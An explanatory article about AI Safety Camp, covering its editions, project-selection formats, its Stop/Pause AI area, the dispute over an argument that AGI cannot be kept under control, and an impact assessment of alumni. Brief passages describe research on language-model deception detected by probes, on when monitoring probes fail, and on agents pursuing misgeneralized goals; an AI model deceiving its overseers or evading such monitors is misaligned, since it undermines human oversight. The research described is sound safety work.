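# AI Safety Camp: how the volunteer research programme works, what it has produced and how it is funded

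## How the camp began and how an edition runs

AI Safety Camp (AISC) is a small non-profit programme in which teams of newcomers to AI safety each work on one project for about three months. AI safety is the field concerned with keeping advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Work in the field ranges from mathematics and experiments on AI models to policy and sometimes campaigning. The first camp was a ten-day retreat in 2018. The programme now runs online and part-time, and the organisers have completed eleven editions. Editions are numbered, so AISC9 is the ninth, which ran in early 2024.

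Many people had read about the risks of AI and hoped to research them, but few experts had time to train anyone. A doctorate was a slow and costly way for newcomers to find out whether the work suited them. In their project proposal of February 2018, *AI Safety Research Camp*, the founders offered an "on-ramp" that would use little expert time. Participants would learn by attempting a real research question together, and experienced researchers would mainly help sharpen the question at the start and comment on drafts at the end. The founders expected this to favour incremental work, such as a question from the "future work" section of a recent paper. They accepted this in order to produce researchers who could take bigger risks later.

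### The first camp

The idea for the camp came from Linda Linsefors, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics, had studied AI safety online for about a year and wanted people to work with. In November 2017 she went to EA Global London, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. By the end of the conference she had a vague plan to rent a venue and invite others to try doing research together.

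The other organisers joined more or less by accident, according to AI Safety Camp's account of the first edition. Tom McGrath, a mathematics PhD student at Imperial College London, overheard Linsefors describing the plan. She met Remmelt Ellen, who ran operations for Effective Altruism Netherlands, at a house where she was couchsurfing. Linsefors and Ellen started a Facebook group, and two more organisers joined through it: Nandi Schoots, a data scientist with a master's in pure mathematics, and David Kristoffersson, a former project manager at Ericsson. The core team was in place within a week. McGrath took charge of preparing the teams, Ellen handled meetings and logistics, Schoots handled interviews and the programme, and Kristoffersson handled international contacts.

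They planned a small trial on Gran Canaria in April 2018 and a full camp in the summer. Then 32 people applied, far too many for the twelve-person flat on hold for the trial, so the organisers booked a whole hostel and ran the full camp three months early. They interviewed every applicant and accepted 25. Four could not come, which left 21 people in five teams. (AI Safety Camp's later statistics differ slightly, with 31 applicants, 27 acceptances and 20 participants.)

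The teams first spent about six weeks preparing online. Some divided up the reading; others wrote research proposals and sent them to senior researchers, among them Victoria Krakovna, Stuart Armstrong and Owain Evans. They then spent ten days on the island, mostly doing research in their teams, and presented their ideas on the fourth day and their results on the tenth. In between, there were sessions for teams that had got stuck. In "research ducking" one person explains a problem aloud to a partner, and in a "Hamming circle" a small group discusses each member's most pressing obstacle in turn. A few participants found these sessions surprisingly useful, but the sessions took time from the working day, and the organisers advised their successors to make them optional and hold them in the evening.

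Participants rated the camp 4.75 out of five on average, but the way teams formed only 3.39. The organisers had accepted people on condition that they found a team, so accepted applicants could not be sure of taking part, and topics, teams and advisers all had to be settled at the same time. One team of five later split in two because its topic was too small.

### Eleven editions and their organisers

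Most of the founders were exhausted after Gran Canaria. Several participants took over and ran the second camp near Prague that October with the Czech effective altruism association. The table uses the organisers' statistics for the first ten editions and AI Safety Camp's *11th edition*, a web page with that edition's projects and calendar.

| Edition | Dates | Place | Participants | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
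| AISC1 | April 2018 | Gran Canaria | 20 | 5 |
| AISC2 | October 2018 | near Prague | 27 | 10 |
| AISC3 | April–May 2019 | Madrid | 28 | 9 |
| AISC4 | May 2020 | online | 24 | 6 |
| AISC5 | January–May 2021 | online | 22 | 12 |
| AISC6 | January–June 2022 | online | 45 | 13 |
| AISC7 | October 2022 | near Prague | 11 | 3 "spaces" |
| AISC8 | March–June 2023 | online | 65 | 16 |
| AISC9 | January–April 2024 | online | 122 | 29 |
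| AISC10 | January–April 2025 | online | 156 | 31 |
| AISC11 | January–April 2026 | online | | 27 public projects |

From AISC8 on, the participant column counts only team members. It excludes research leads, the people who proposed and ran the projects, of whom AISC8 had fourteen. The starting month for AISC8 comes from AI Safety Camp's call for applications, which gives a start date of 4 March. The statistics give 4 January, which does not fit the programme length of three and a half months that the organisers advertised.

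The fourth edition was planned for Toronto, but the organisers moved it online in the first spring of the COVID-19 pandemic. They kept the earlier format of ten days of concentrated work, held in early May. AISC5 introduced the longer format a year later, running from late January to the end of May. Since then only AISC7 has been residential. It was an invite-only, ten-day retreat at an ecological centre outside Prague. The organisers accepted twelve people, of whom eleven attended and one worked remotely, and grouped them into three "spaces". AISC7 differs enough from the other editions that anyone tracing the camp's growth from the table should probably leave it out.

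Ellen is the only person who has been involved in every edition. He helped to organise all of them except the second, which he advised. The rest of the team changed almost completely from year to year until 2022. Johannes Heidecke and Jan Kulveit helped to run the second camp, Cynthia Yoon and JJ Hepburn worked on the fourth, and Adam Shimi worked on the sixth. Kristi Uustalu worked on AISC6, AISC7 and AISC8. Linsefors returned for AISC8 and ran AISC9 with only Ellen. Robert Kralisch joined them for AISC10.

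In a funding appeal before AISC11, the camp's organisers announced that Linsefors would take a break from organising and stay on as an adviser. According to a later fundraising page, she has returned to research. The two remaining organisers are Kralisch, who coordinates conceptual and technical research, and Ellen, who coordinates projects that aim to stop or pause AI development.

### Three ways of choosing projects

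In the early editions, participants proposed the topics and formed teams around the most popular ones. On Gran Canaria this left applicants uncertain and also made it hard for the organisers to find advisers, because senior researchers answered emails slowly. Advisers might not reply in time if the organisers waited until the topics were settled, but writing earlier meant contacting specialists in subjects that no team went on to choose. The teams therefore had to look for advisers themselves.

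For AISC6, in 2022, mentors picked the topics. Mentors are experienced researchers who advise a team without being full members of it. The organisers recorded no reason for the change, but it removes the dilemma, because whoever sets the topic already knows the subject and applicants can see what they are applying for. Participants' average rating for mentors and feedback rose from 3.58 in AISC5 to 4.11, but this is weak evidence because only 19 of the 45 participants filled in the form.

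Finding a mentor for every project still placed demands on the people the camp was meant to spare. Since AISC8, in 2023, the proposals have come from research leads, whom the organisers now call project leads. A lead proposes a project, picks the team and then works in it. Leads need some research experience but no standing in the field, so many more people can lead a project than could mentor one. The format also settles the order of steps, which the first organisers had been unable to do. The project comes first, then the person responsible for it, and then the team. The statistics again include no explanation for the change, so this reasoning is inferred from problems the organisers had described earlier.

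The new format let the camp grow from 13 teams with four organisers in AISC6 to 31 teams with three organisers in AISC10. It is less clear whether the format made the camp better for participants. Their average rating of how likely they were to recommend the camp fell from 8.68 out of ten in AISC6 to 7.56 in AISC8, then rose to 8.30 in AISC9. Their satisfaction with their own productivity hardly changed across those three editions, at 3.53, 3.50 and 3.48 out of five.

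One measure that did fall was how likely participants said they were to ask someone outside their own team for help. It averaged 3.28 in 2020, 2.74 in AISC6 and 2.50 in both AISC8 and AISC9. The decline began before the camp introduced research leads, so that change cannot be the whole cause. A decline would be expected as a ten-day gathering turns into separate teams that meet once a week on a call.

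### An edition from September to April

For AISC11, which followed the current routine, the organisers posted the call for project leads on 6 September 2025, with a deadline of 28 September. According to the call, a year of a PhD, an internship at an AI safety organisation or an earlier programme such as AISC was enough experience to lead a research project. Leads of projects to stop harmful AI development needed experience of overseeing that kind of work, or a solid plan for recruiting teammates who had it. Project ideas did not have to be original, but leads had to understand them and credit their source.

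October was for revision. Everyone who applied on time got at least one call with an organiser, and the organiser whose views lay closest to the proposal commented on the document. Former leads and a few other trusted people added comments where they could. Applicants had until 19 October to improve their plans, and the organisers judged only the improved version. They asked four things of it:

- whether success would make the world safer, and by what route;
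- whether a remote team could do the work in three months;
- what harm the project might cause, above all by making AI more capable faster than it made AI safer;
- whether the lead had the skill, time and commitment to see it through.

During screening, Kralisch accepted 19 of 31 proposals in the research area, and Ellen's area grew to ten projects. The total of 29 is two more than the 27 on the public list.

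On 1 November, a week later than first planned, the organisers published the projects and opened applications to join them. The projects in AI Safety Camp's announcement varied widely. One team would make a YouTube channel of short videos about losing control of AI, and another would simulate markets in permits for large training runs. A third would study "probes", simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity for worrying behaviour, to find out when they fail. Jobst Heitzig proposed software agents that would gently increase the long-term power of humans, instead of maximising some measure of utility as agents are usually designed to do.

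Applications closed on 23 November, and leads had until 21 December to choose their teams. The organisers have not published application figures for AISC11. For AISC10, the year before, 418 people applied, 258 had interviews, 173 received invitations and 156 joined. A person can officially belong to only one team, though AI Safety Camp said in its announcement of that edition that members could help on others.

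The working period opened with a weekend on 10 and 11 January 2026 and ran until 19 April. Each team met weekly and arranged its own hours in between. Both leads and members committed to ten hours a week, or roughly 140 hours over the fourteen weeks. Not every project finishes. In AISC9, the organisers noted five cancellations and two projects that split. The calendar put final presentations on 24–27 April, probably at an online conference, and Remmelt Ellen's forum page has an announcement of an online "unconference" on the same dates. Some teams carry on afterwards. The organisers advise members to commit only to the official period at first, and to continue if the team works well together.

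The organisers decide which projects run and help to shape the plans. The lead does almost everything after that, including reviewing applications, selecting the team and guiding the work. Leads set very different entry requirements. The one studying probes asked for minimal background knowledge. Another, whose project was about consumers' leverage over AI companies, closed it to "rationalists, transhumanists, etc.", saying that its goal was alignment with the values of most people. The organisers don't require projects to share a view of the problem. On the AISC11 page, they set the standard as a "plausible theory of change, under some reasonable assumptions" and tell applicants to judge for themselves which projects they believe in. Organisers can also lead projects, as Ellen did in the same edition with a writers' circle for critiques of AI firms.

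### The twelfth edition

The organisers began raising money for AISC12 in March 2026. They wrote on their fundraising page that they planned to develop more projects in areas they considered neglected, particularly slowing down AI development, and to question applicants' research assumptions more rigorously before accepting a project.

cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), an independent directory of ways into the field, lists team applications as opening on 13 November and closing on 29 November. The entry does not give a project count or number the edition, but AISC12 is next in line. The directory is dated 4 November, before applications were due to open, so it does not show whether they opened on time. If the organisers keep to the pattern of the last three editions, the teams will start work in January 2027.

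### Two answers to a shortage of experts

AISC is usually compared with MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), which cleverhack describes as the largest and best-known technical research programme in AI safety. MATS participants work full-time for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London with a mentor from a major lab, and some stay for a further six to twelve months. They receive a stipend and money for computing. MATS builds its streams around particular people. The mentors in its *AI Futures Project* stream, for example, include Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the widely read *AI 2027* forecast. At AISC, a newcomer may instead work under someone a year into a PhD.

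Both programmes respond to the scarcity that the camp's founders described in 2018, but in opposite ways. MATS concentrates expert time on a few people. The case for this is strong if research judgement passes mainly from person to person. A good mentor knows which questions are worth asking and can tell a student in the second week that an approach has already failed elsewhere. If mentors' attention is the field's scarcest resource, it makes sense to give it to people who have shown they can use it and who can work full time. A MATS participant who works forty hours a week for twelve weeks puts in about 480 hours, more than three times as many as an AISC member. This approach disadvantages the people MATS turns away and research directions that no available mentor favours.

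AISC tries to need less expert time. The organisers say it reaches participants outside the usual hubs of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, recruits people from fields such as law and hardware design, and supports research directions that others neglect. They make these arguments in appeals for money, so they have an interest in saying so, but the design does make such things easier, partly because ten hours a week fits around a job or a degree. Erik Leklem, a member of an AISC11 team on public mobilisation, wrote in a comment on the fundraiser that the camp had helped to prompt a move from a US government career in national security to AI safety. Someone in that position can try the new field before leaving the old one. The weakness is that an inexperienced project lead can pick a bad question, and after the October review there may be nobody in the project who would notice.

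AISC turns some applicants away, but it gives newcomers a chance more readily than other programmes do. cleverhack cites a May 2026 estimate that selective full-time programmes accept around 3–10% of applicants and part-time remote ones closer to 20%. AISC10 invited 41% of those who applied to join a team, and AISC9 accepted 65%. These percentages are a poor measure of applicants' quality, because a demanding programme puts many people off before they apply.

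Which design does more good depends largely on how much a first project gains from expert supervision and how well anyone can pick out future researchers before they have done any research, both of which are hard to observe. A programme like MATS loses little by turning most people away if its selectors are good at spotting future researchers, but if they are poor at it, a cheap trial open to many more people will find some whom they would have missed. The two programmes can also supply people to each other. Completing MATS is one of the qualifications for leading an AISC research project, and at least nine of the 31 leads in AISC10 had been through the camp before.

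## How projects to stop or restrict AI entered the programme

In 2018 the founders said the camp was only for people who had already decided to work on alignment, research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. By 2024 the camp had a separate area for projects to stop companies from building some AI systems.

The area grew out of a change in Remmelt Ellen's views. After about three years of thought, he concluded that nobody could keep artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe in the long run. He uses "AGI" to mean machinery that learns, acts and eventually maintains itself without people. The idea had reached the camp by the AISC7 retreat in late 2022. The camp's AISC11 fundraising page lists a project from that retreat called "AGI Inherent Non-Safety".

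The area was first called "Do Not Build Uncontrollable AI". In the comments on Remmelt and Linsefors's funding appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* (2024), Ellen, who posts as Remmelt, said he wanted people who thought that the field was not on track to control AGI, that there were fundamental limits to controlling it, or that corporations were already doing growing harm by scaling up AI. He held all three views but required only one. The organisers renamed the area "Stop/Pause AI" for AISC10.

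Each organiser can accept a project without the others' consent, and all of them then support it. Linsefors described this rule in January 2024, when she and Ellen ran separate "streams", and again a year later, after Kralisch had joined them. She wrote that not all of them liked every project the others accepted, but they agreed that the diversity was worth it. If projects had needed everyone's agreement, any organiser could have vetoed another's area.

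### The size of the area

These counts come from the lists the organisers published when they opened team applications, so they include projects that may never have run.

| Edition | Projects listed | Stop/Pause projects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC9 (2024) | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| AISC10 (2025) | 32 | 5 | 16% |
| AISC11 (2026) | 27 | 5 | 19% |

Two of the five projects to stop or restrict AI in AISC10 still needed a lead when applications opened. The five don't include Ellen's own project that year, on a mathematical version of the uncontrollability argument, because AI Safety Camp put it under "Evaluate risks from AI".

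Projects to stop or restrict AI are harder to count in AISC11. Five projects in the announcement set out to stop AI or build opposition to it. AI Safety Camp's web page listed them under the heading "Let's not build what we can't control", though a copy of that page has only four. The next heading, about "wiser stakeholder decision-making", covers another five, including projects on consumer pressure on AI companies, permits for large training runs and the psychological risks of chatbots. Ellen's area had ten projects after screening, the same as the two groups combined, so he probably coordinated both. If only the first group is counted, the area has grown slowly, from one project in seven to nearly one in five. If both are counted, it made up 37% of AISC11, but half of those projects would restrict or redirect AI without trying to stop it.

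### What the teams did

Ellen had wanted to take AI companies to court. On Manifund, a website where donors fund projects publicly, he told a prospective donor that lawsuits are "business as usual" because they deal with concrete harms and the law, and leave ideological differences aside. The donor doubted that suing companies would cause less conflict than cooperating with them, and would rather have paid him to lead a protest march.

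Remmelt and Linsefors listed copyright litigation among the subjects for AISC9, but the copyright work that team member Marcel Mir later described was regulatory. The team was designing a simple way for AI developers to disclose their training data, as the EU AI Act requires for copyright purposes. Mir, who had just finished a master's degree in technology law, fitted the design to European copyright and privacy law. The team submitted it to a consultation by the EU's AI Office in the summer of 2024, and artists' organisations took an interest. In a comment on the AISC11 fundraiser, Mir said the team was still pushing for its solution with people working on the EU's code of practice. Mir returned in AISC10 to lead a similar Stop/Pause project, a course on gaps in the law that AI developers could exploit.

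Another AISC9 team, led by Tristan Williams, looked at whether people influence policy by contacting their legislators. LessWrong, a discussion forum widely used in AI safety, lists their write-up, *Talking to Congress*, under March 2024 in its *AI Safety Camp* index. Williams later said that two team members had gone from being interested in AI safety to focusing on it, and that at least one of them credited the project with a significant part in the change.

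The AISC10 projects were closer to activism. The Growing PauseAI project worked for PauseAI, a grassroots organisation that wants a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI systems. Its lead, Chris Gerrby, planned to study how other movements had grown quickly and to write an official strategy for raising PauseAI's active membership within six to twelve months. In their published summary, the team of five said only that they had explored several ways of scaling the movement, not whether PauseAI had gained any members.

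A more ambitious proposal, for the non-violent activist group Stop AI, was to make short videos that would reach a million people a week and draw viewers into a regular mobilisation call. That spring a Stop/Pause team, presumably the same one, made short videos and handed out flyers several days a week for three months. It talked to thousands of people in San Francisco, far fewer than the million a week the videos were meant to reach.

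The public descriptions of the AISC11 projects are plans written before the teams started. The YouTube project aimed for 1,000 subscribers and a channel that could cover its costs. Will Petillo's team planned to model how an international treaty to pause AI might come about, without assuming that a treaty was the best goal. Ananthi Al Ramiah's project on public mobilisation, one of the broader group of ten, planned to study earlier campaigns over car safety and net neutrality, then run survey experiments to test which messages increase public demand for responsible use of AI. Her proposal discussed a critic's warning that a mass movement for AI safety could look manufactured or that powerful funders could capture it.

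### Why the organisers host them

Ellen thinks that technical safety work can make matters worse. In his view, researchers follow behind companies, trying to contain models already in use, and their partial fixes help the companies look safe while they go on building dangerous systems. He calls this "safety-washing". The organisers expressed the same concern in the AISC11 appeal, where they wrote that they considered jobs at OpenAI net negative, although the same page listed an alumnus's job there among the camp's outcomes. Ellen began in 2015 as a movement-builder for effective altruism and has said he never imagined becoming so critical of it. He now looks for allies among artists, privacy advocates, workers and environmentalists.

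Linsefors also supported hosting projects to stop or restrict AI, but her reasons don't depend on Ellen being right about control. She thinks alignment is probably technically possible, though she isn't sure, and that researchers need more time to solve it. Projects that slow AI down could give them that time, so she was happy to host them as long as their side effects were not too bad. She described her approach to choosing projects as "lets try everything".

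Kralisch, on the technical side, is an alignment researcher whose work includes AI designs that are easier to interpret. Ellen, giving his own reasons for the Stop/Pause area, noted that Kralisch would think differently about the projects he supports.

### The uncontrollability argument

Ellen credits the argument to Forrest Landry, whom the camp introduced to applicants as a polymath. By his own count, Remmelt has tried to summarise it more than ten times. In a version he gave while defending the camp in the winter of 2024–25, with its conclusion filled in from his other posts, it runs roughly as follows:

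1. A more intelligent system needs more components that process information. "Intelligence" here means the capacity to transform patterns in data.
2. The components interact with one another and with the world around them, and the possible interactions multiply faster than the components do. As a simple illustration, 10 components form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.
3. Some of the resulting effects help the components that cause them to persist or spread. Evolution can select for those effects even if nobody designed them.
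4. A control system, including one inside the AI, can correct only the effects that it can detect, model and evaluate. These are always fewer than the effects on which selection can act, and the gap widens as the system grows.
5. Over time the machinery changes its surroundings to suit its own survival. Those changes are eventually deadly to people.

The fourth step claims that in a system of *n* components, the range of effects the system can control, *C*(*n*), is smaller than the range open to selection, *E*(*n*), and that the difference grows with *n*. Landry's "hashiness model" is a toy model meant to demonstrate this.

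Even if the inequality holds, a controller need not model every effect to keep the important ones within bounds, just as a thermostat can hold a room at 20 degrees without tracking the air molecules. The conclusion also requires that the effects a controller misses include lethal ones, and that selection can build on them before anything corrects the problem. Computers copy information with very few errors, which leaves less variation for selection to act on than in living things. Ellen replies that error correction has limits in practice.

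During AISC6, participant Lucius Bushnaq debated the argument with Ellen and Landry in a shared document. Ellen recalls Bushnaq arguing that a superintelligent AI would be powerful enough to control whatever effects evolution could select for. Ellen considers this unsound because he thinks that as an AI becomes more intelligent, the number of interactions it has to control always grows faster than its ability to control them.

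A mathematical treatment might settle that. For AISC10, Ellen recruited a team to construct a proof of AGI "uncontainability" from the hashiness model. Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher who had written with Landry before, put the model into mathematical notation. The team asked which parameters matter for controlling an agent, and whether the resources needed for control grow linearly, exponentially or in sudden jumps. If those resources grew only linearly, a growing system might well keep up. The team later described the result as "a first, exploratory step". When AISC10 ended, the project had neither proved nor refuted the argument, and the argument's central premise was still an open question.

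### The dispute over Ellen's role

In January 2024 the AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa commented on the appeal by Ellen and Linsefors, asking whether funders had good reasons for turning the camp down. He was concerned partly that Ellen kept sharing Landry's writing, which Kwa was 90% sure was "obvious crankery". Kwa cited Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, who had said that scientists in general would probably see it that way. Kwa argued that if Ellen couldn't tell crankery from good research, it mattered because Ellen chose projects.

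Ellen objected that Kwa was relying on other people's reactions. He pointed out that Sandberg had discussed the argument in depth for six hours, although this is also evidence about someone's reaction. He conceded that some of the posts he had shared were not polished enough and had caused friction. Laplace, a commenter who attended in 2022, agreed that Ellen's technical posts were cranky but said the programme had been "fantastic" even though Ellen was already posting them then.

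The argument resumed a year later, during the fundraiser for AISC11. Oliver Habryka had earlier advised the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, not to support the camp, for other reasons. He now called stopping AI "pretty reasonable and good" and wrote that he would have considered filling the funding gap himself if Ellen had not "gone off the deep end". When Ellen asked for specifics, Habryka said that Ellen's arguments were incomprehensible, that Ellen made wrong statements with great confidence and that he reacted badly when people tried to explain the problems. Ellen protested that the forum was sidelining someone with unpopular ideas because of a judgement given without reasons. Habryka answered that people had already spent many hours giving Ellen reasons.

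Habryka favoured stopping AI but rejected Ellen's case for it. Others objected to the aim itself. One former participant withheld support partly because of Ellen's "stop AI" activism. Austin Chen, who made a small donation on Manifund, disliked the polarisation that stop/pause campaigns bring and thought it might even be good for AGI to come sooner. Ellen replied to Chen that slowing development would give alignment researchers more time, which is close to Linsefors's reason and does not rest on Landry's argument.

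Bushnaq's case was the reverse of Habryka's. He still found Landry's argument unconvincing and thought "crank" was a harsh but roughly accurate word for Ellen's position on it. Ellen replied that being unconvinced was not a counterargument, and that Bushnaq had not examined the reasoning closely enough to use the word. Bushnaq said he still liked and respected Ellen, and he backed the camp again because he thought its record was very good.

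On whether Ellen's views affect the other projects, Linsefors said that he handled only logistics for projects outside his area. Other organisers select those projects, and the leads then run them. She also credited Ellen with the camp's survival because he was the organiser who had stayed. She estimated that without a long-term organiser, the camp would have about a 50% chance of ending each year. Ellen had hired Linsefors and is her friend, so she is hardly neutral, but few people have seen as much of how he works.

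Habryka thought the camp had become worse in recent editions, though he was not very confident and relied partly on what people near it had told him. He also said he had heard three or four conversations in which people hesitated about AISC because of Ellen. Bushnaq, who was close to the camps, had not heard of any decline, and Habryka's comments gave him "serious pause".

Applications for AISC10 rose by 65%, according to AI Safety Camp, so Ellen's reputation was not keeping newcomers away in large numbers. His reputation could still have put off experienced people, who are fewer and more likely to know about the dispute. Ellen accepted that there was some spillover, writing in the discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp* that people could associate his public criticism of AI labs and their funders with the camp, and that he wanted to word that criticism more carefully. Harm to the camp's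 reputation is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured it. There is less reason to think that his views change a technical team's weekly work.

### Slowing AI in the twelfth edition

Until AISC11, the Stop/Pause area depended mostly on what people proposed. That could change with AISC12, for which the organisers plan more work on slowing AI. The camp's appeal used the word "incubating", which suggests that the organisers would help to start projects as well as choose among them. Ellen was already helping to start such work outside the camp, including a film, and AISC10 had advertised two Stop/Pause projects before anyone had agreed to lead them. In early 2025 Ellen wrote that, as an organiser, he was most excited by the prospect of more stop/pause projects in 2026.

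In AISC11, Stop AI told applicants to its recruitment project that permanent control of a superintelligent AI is as impossible as perpetual motion. The organisers plan to question applicants more strictly for AISC12. If they hold Stop/Pause proposals to the new standard, a lead who makes that claim will have to defend it.

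## What projects and alumni have produced, and what the camp can take credit for

Campaigns are a small part of what AISC teams do. Most projects are technical research or policy work, and the usual product is a blog post or some code. A few have led to conference papers, large grants or new organisations. Working out how many of these results would have happened without the camp is much harder than listing them, and the main attempt to do so is based on eight people.

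### Six projects

At AISC1, James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse asked how a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error which actions bring reward, would fare when its surroundings react to its habits, as they do in Newcomb's problem. In this puzzle from decision theory, a reliable predictor offers a player two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds $1 million, but only if the predictor has forecast that the player will leave the open box behind.

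If the agent nearly always takes only the closed box, the predictor fills it, and on the rare occasions when the agent takes both boxes it gets $1,001,000. The agent therefore learns to take both, so the predictor stops filling the closed box and the agent ends up with $1,000. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* proves that agents of a common type can settle only on a policy whose actions look best given that the agent already follows it. In some environments, no optimal policy meets this condition. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper for a spotlight presentation in 2021, more than three years after the camp.

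An AISC5 team studied agents that stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and their colleagues trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* appeared at ICML, another leading conference, in 2022, and the YouTube educator Robert Miles made a video about the work.

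At AISC6, Lucius Bushnaq, Avery Griffin and Callum McDougall asked why some networks are modular, or made of parts that work fairly independently. A neural network that split cleanly into parts would be easier to inspect. The team surveyed biologists' explanations of modularity, looked for a good mathematical definition, and published ten proposed experiments for other people to run. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $125,000 for follow-up work. According to Bushnaq, the project continued for two years, at first on grants and then at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In the discussion of *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, he said that Apollo's work on how AI models function internally had "some relationship" with ideas he developed at the camp. The organisers counted six alumni at Apollo, including two co-founders.

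The AISC8 policy team worked on the EU AI Act, which requires makers of high-risk systems to manage risks but leaves the details to technical standards. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* (2023) describes how the team turned academic findings into draft text formatted as standards, mostly on risk management for general-purpose AI. Its lead, Koen Holtman, already sat on the European committee writing the standards and could propose the text there. The project became an organisation, AI Standards Lab. Ariel Gil, a team member who went on to work there, wrote in January 2025 that without the project the standards "would be a lot weaker" and he would have started full-time work in the field at least a year later. The camp's contribution was to give Holtman a team, since he would presumably have worked on the standards anyway.

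Two AISC10 teams ran experiments on language models. One tested whether models revise their beliefs consistently. For two hypotheses *A* and *B* and a piece of evidence *E*, Bayes' theorem requires that

log [*P*(*A*|*E*) / *P*(*B*|*E*)] − log [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)] = log [*P*(*E*|*A*) / *P*(*E*|*B*)].

The left side is how far the evidence moves the odds, and the right side is how much better *A* predicts the evidence than *B* does. The team devised a score for how closely a model's probabilities follow the theorem. When they applied it to five families of models, they found that larger and more capable models followed the theorem more closely.

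The other team trained probes to detect deception from a model's internal activity. The probes did about as well as the usual alternative, having a second language model judge the output. A paper from Apollo, written at the same time, reported a similar result. The AISC team had a workshop submission ready about six weeks after starting and later won free computing time for more experiments.

### Grants, jobs and organisations

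By early 2025, AI Safety Camp listed eleven projects that had gone on to receive grants totalling $1.4 million. The itemised amounts add up to $1.378 million.

| Edition | Project | Follow-on grants | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC8 | Policy proposals for high-risk AI | $594,000 | 43% |
| AISC7 | AGI inherent non-safety | $305,000 | 22% |
| AISC3 | Modelling cooperation | $240,000 | 17% |
| AISC6 | Modularity | $125,000 | 9% |
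| AISC5 | Multi-objective alignment | $46,000 | 3% |
| AISC1 | Bounded rationality | $30,000 | 2% |
| AISC4, 5, 6 and 9 | Five other projects | $38,000 | 3% |

Two projects received 65% of the money. The larger is Holtman's, which had several funders. The other, led by Ellen, is the work on Landry's uncontrollability argument, which received $305,000. Ellen and Landry were already debating the argument during AISC6, before the retreat that the list credits for the project, so the camp has a weak claim to credit for that funding. The median project on the list received $30,000, and around nine in ten of the teams up to AISC9 do not appear on it.

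The organisers also say that the camp has led to 43 jobs in AI safety and that alumni have founded ten organisations. Their breakdown lists 41 positions: 29 jobs, one contract, four scholar positions and seven internships. The figure of 43 therefore evidently counts internships as jobs. The employers include Google DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI, Redwood Research and Conjecture. The breakdown also lists all ten organisations, including Apollo and the training provider BlueDot. The organisers trace only three organisations to conversations at the camp: Arb Research, AI Safety Support and AI Standards Lab.

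Marius Hobbhahn, an Apollo co-founder who attended AISC6, said the camp had influenced his decision to go deeper into AI safety but had mattered less to him than MATS. The camp may likewise have been one step among several for the other six organisations.

The organisers do not count every job on the list as a success, because they have a low opinion of jobs at OpenAI. Ellen told a prospective donor that alumni going to OpenAI and DeepMind "would be a reason not to donate to us". An outside assessor who counts careers may therefore credit the camp for jobs that the organisers consider harmful.

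### Counting new researchers

*Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (2024) lists Michael Pokorny, who left Google for OpenAI's Superalignment team, among the camp's successful alumni, though Holton and Yagudin thought the camp had probably played a smaller part in his career than in some others.

Sam Holton carried out the investigation for Arb, a research consultancy. The investigation started from a simple model in which a field's output is the product of the number of researchers, their effort, their productivity and how well the field allocates them to projects. A short camp can't do much to the last three in the long run, and all three have a ceiling. Holton and Yagudin therefore concentrated on how many people became AI safety researchers who would not have without AISC.

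Holton and Yagudin looked up the careers of 101 people from AISC4, AISC5 and AISC6. Twenty-one (20.8%) had published on AI after the camp but not before, excluding the camp project and its follow-ups. The two researchers then removed anyone with earlier research experience in AI or a related field. That left eight people (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course, including Fabien Roger, by then at Redwood Research, and Alex Mallen, at the research group EleutherAI. The organisers' statistics give 91 participants for those editions, but using that total would barely change the percentages.

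They also surveyed participants from every edition, and 24 replied, about a tenth of the total. Four said the camp was pivotal to their starting alignment research, and eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the people who didn't reply, the rate is 4 in 249, or 1.6%. Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that the rate was 5–10%.

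The cost of each new researcher is then the annual budget divided by the product of the number of participants and the conversion rate. Holton and Yagudin assumed 100 participants a year and took the budgets from the organisers' proposals.

| Annual budget | 5% converted | 10% converted |
|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $12,000 | $6,000 |
| $300,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |

The headline range of $12,000–$30,000 consists of the two middle results. The highest result is ten times the lowest, and the other conversion rates would widen the range further. The cost per new researcher would be between about $37,000 and $187,000 at a rate of 1.6%, and between $2,900 and $14,400 at 20.8%. Even if Holton classified all eight people correctly, the 95% confidence interval with a sample of 101 is roughly 4–15%.

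The conversion rates also describe camps held between 2020 and 2022, while the budgets were for future ones. The cheaper budget did not cover continuous support for teams during their projects, according to *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, so it is optimistic to expect the old conversion rate at that price.

### Would they have become researchers anyway?

The assessment had no comparison group. People who apply to AISC already care about AI safety, and some would have started publishing within a few years without the camp. Following the careers of applicants whom the camp narrowly rejected would have given some idea of how many. Holton and Yagudin acknowledged the problem and tried to reduce it by excluding experienced researchers, but a motivated newcomer might also have published without the camp.

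Holton had expected to find hardly anyone whose career the camp had really changed, and was surprised by how many people owed their position in the field to AISC. The assessment names Bushnaq as the most impactful of those who called the camp pivotal. He thought that without AISC6 he would probably have entered the field at least a year later, and might never have entered it.

Bringing someone into AI safety work sooner has some value, but Arb's method doesn't count it. JJ Hepburn, who attended AISC3 and helped to organise AISC4, estimated that he started full-time AI safety work at least 18 months sooner because of the camp. Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, argued in the comments on the assessment that his own programme does much of its good by speeding up people who might have become researchers anyway. He also thought Holton and Yagudin had overlooked people who learn to lead research,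 whom he believed the field was most short of. Holton agreed that this would be a useful follow-up and explained that Arb had generally treated effects it could not measure as negligible, to keep the estimate conservative.

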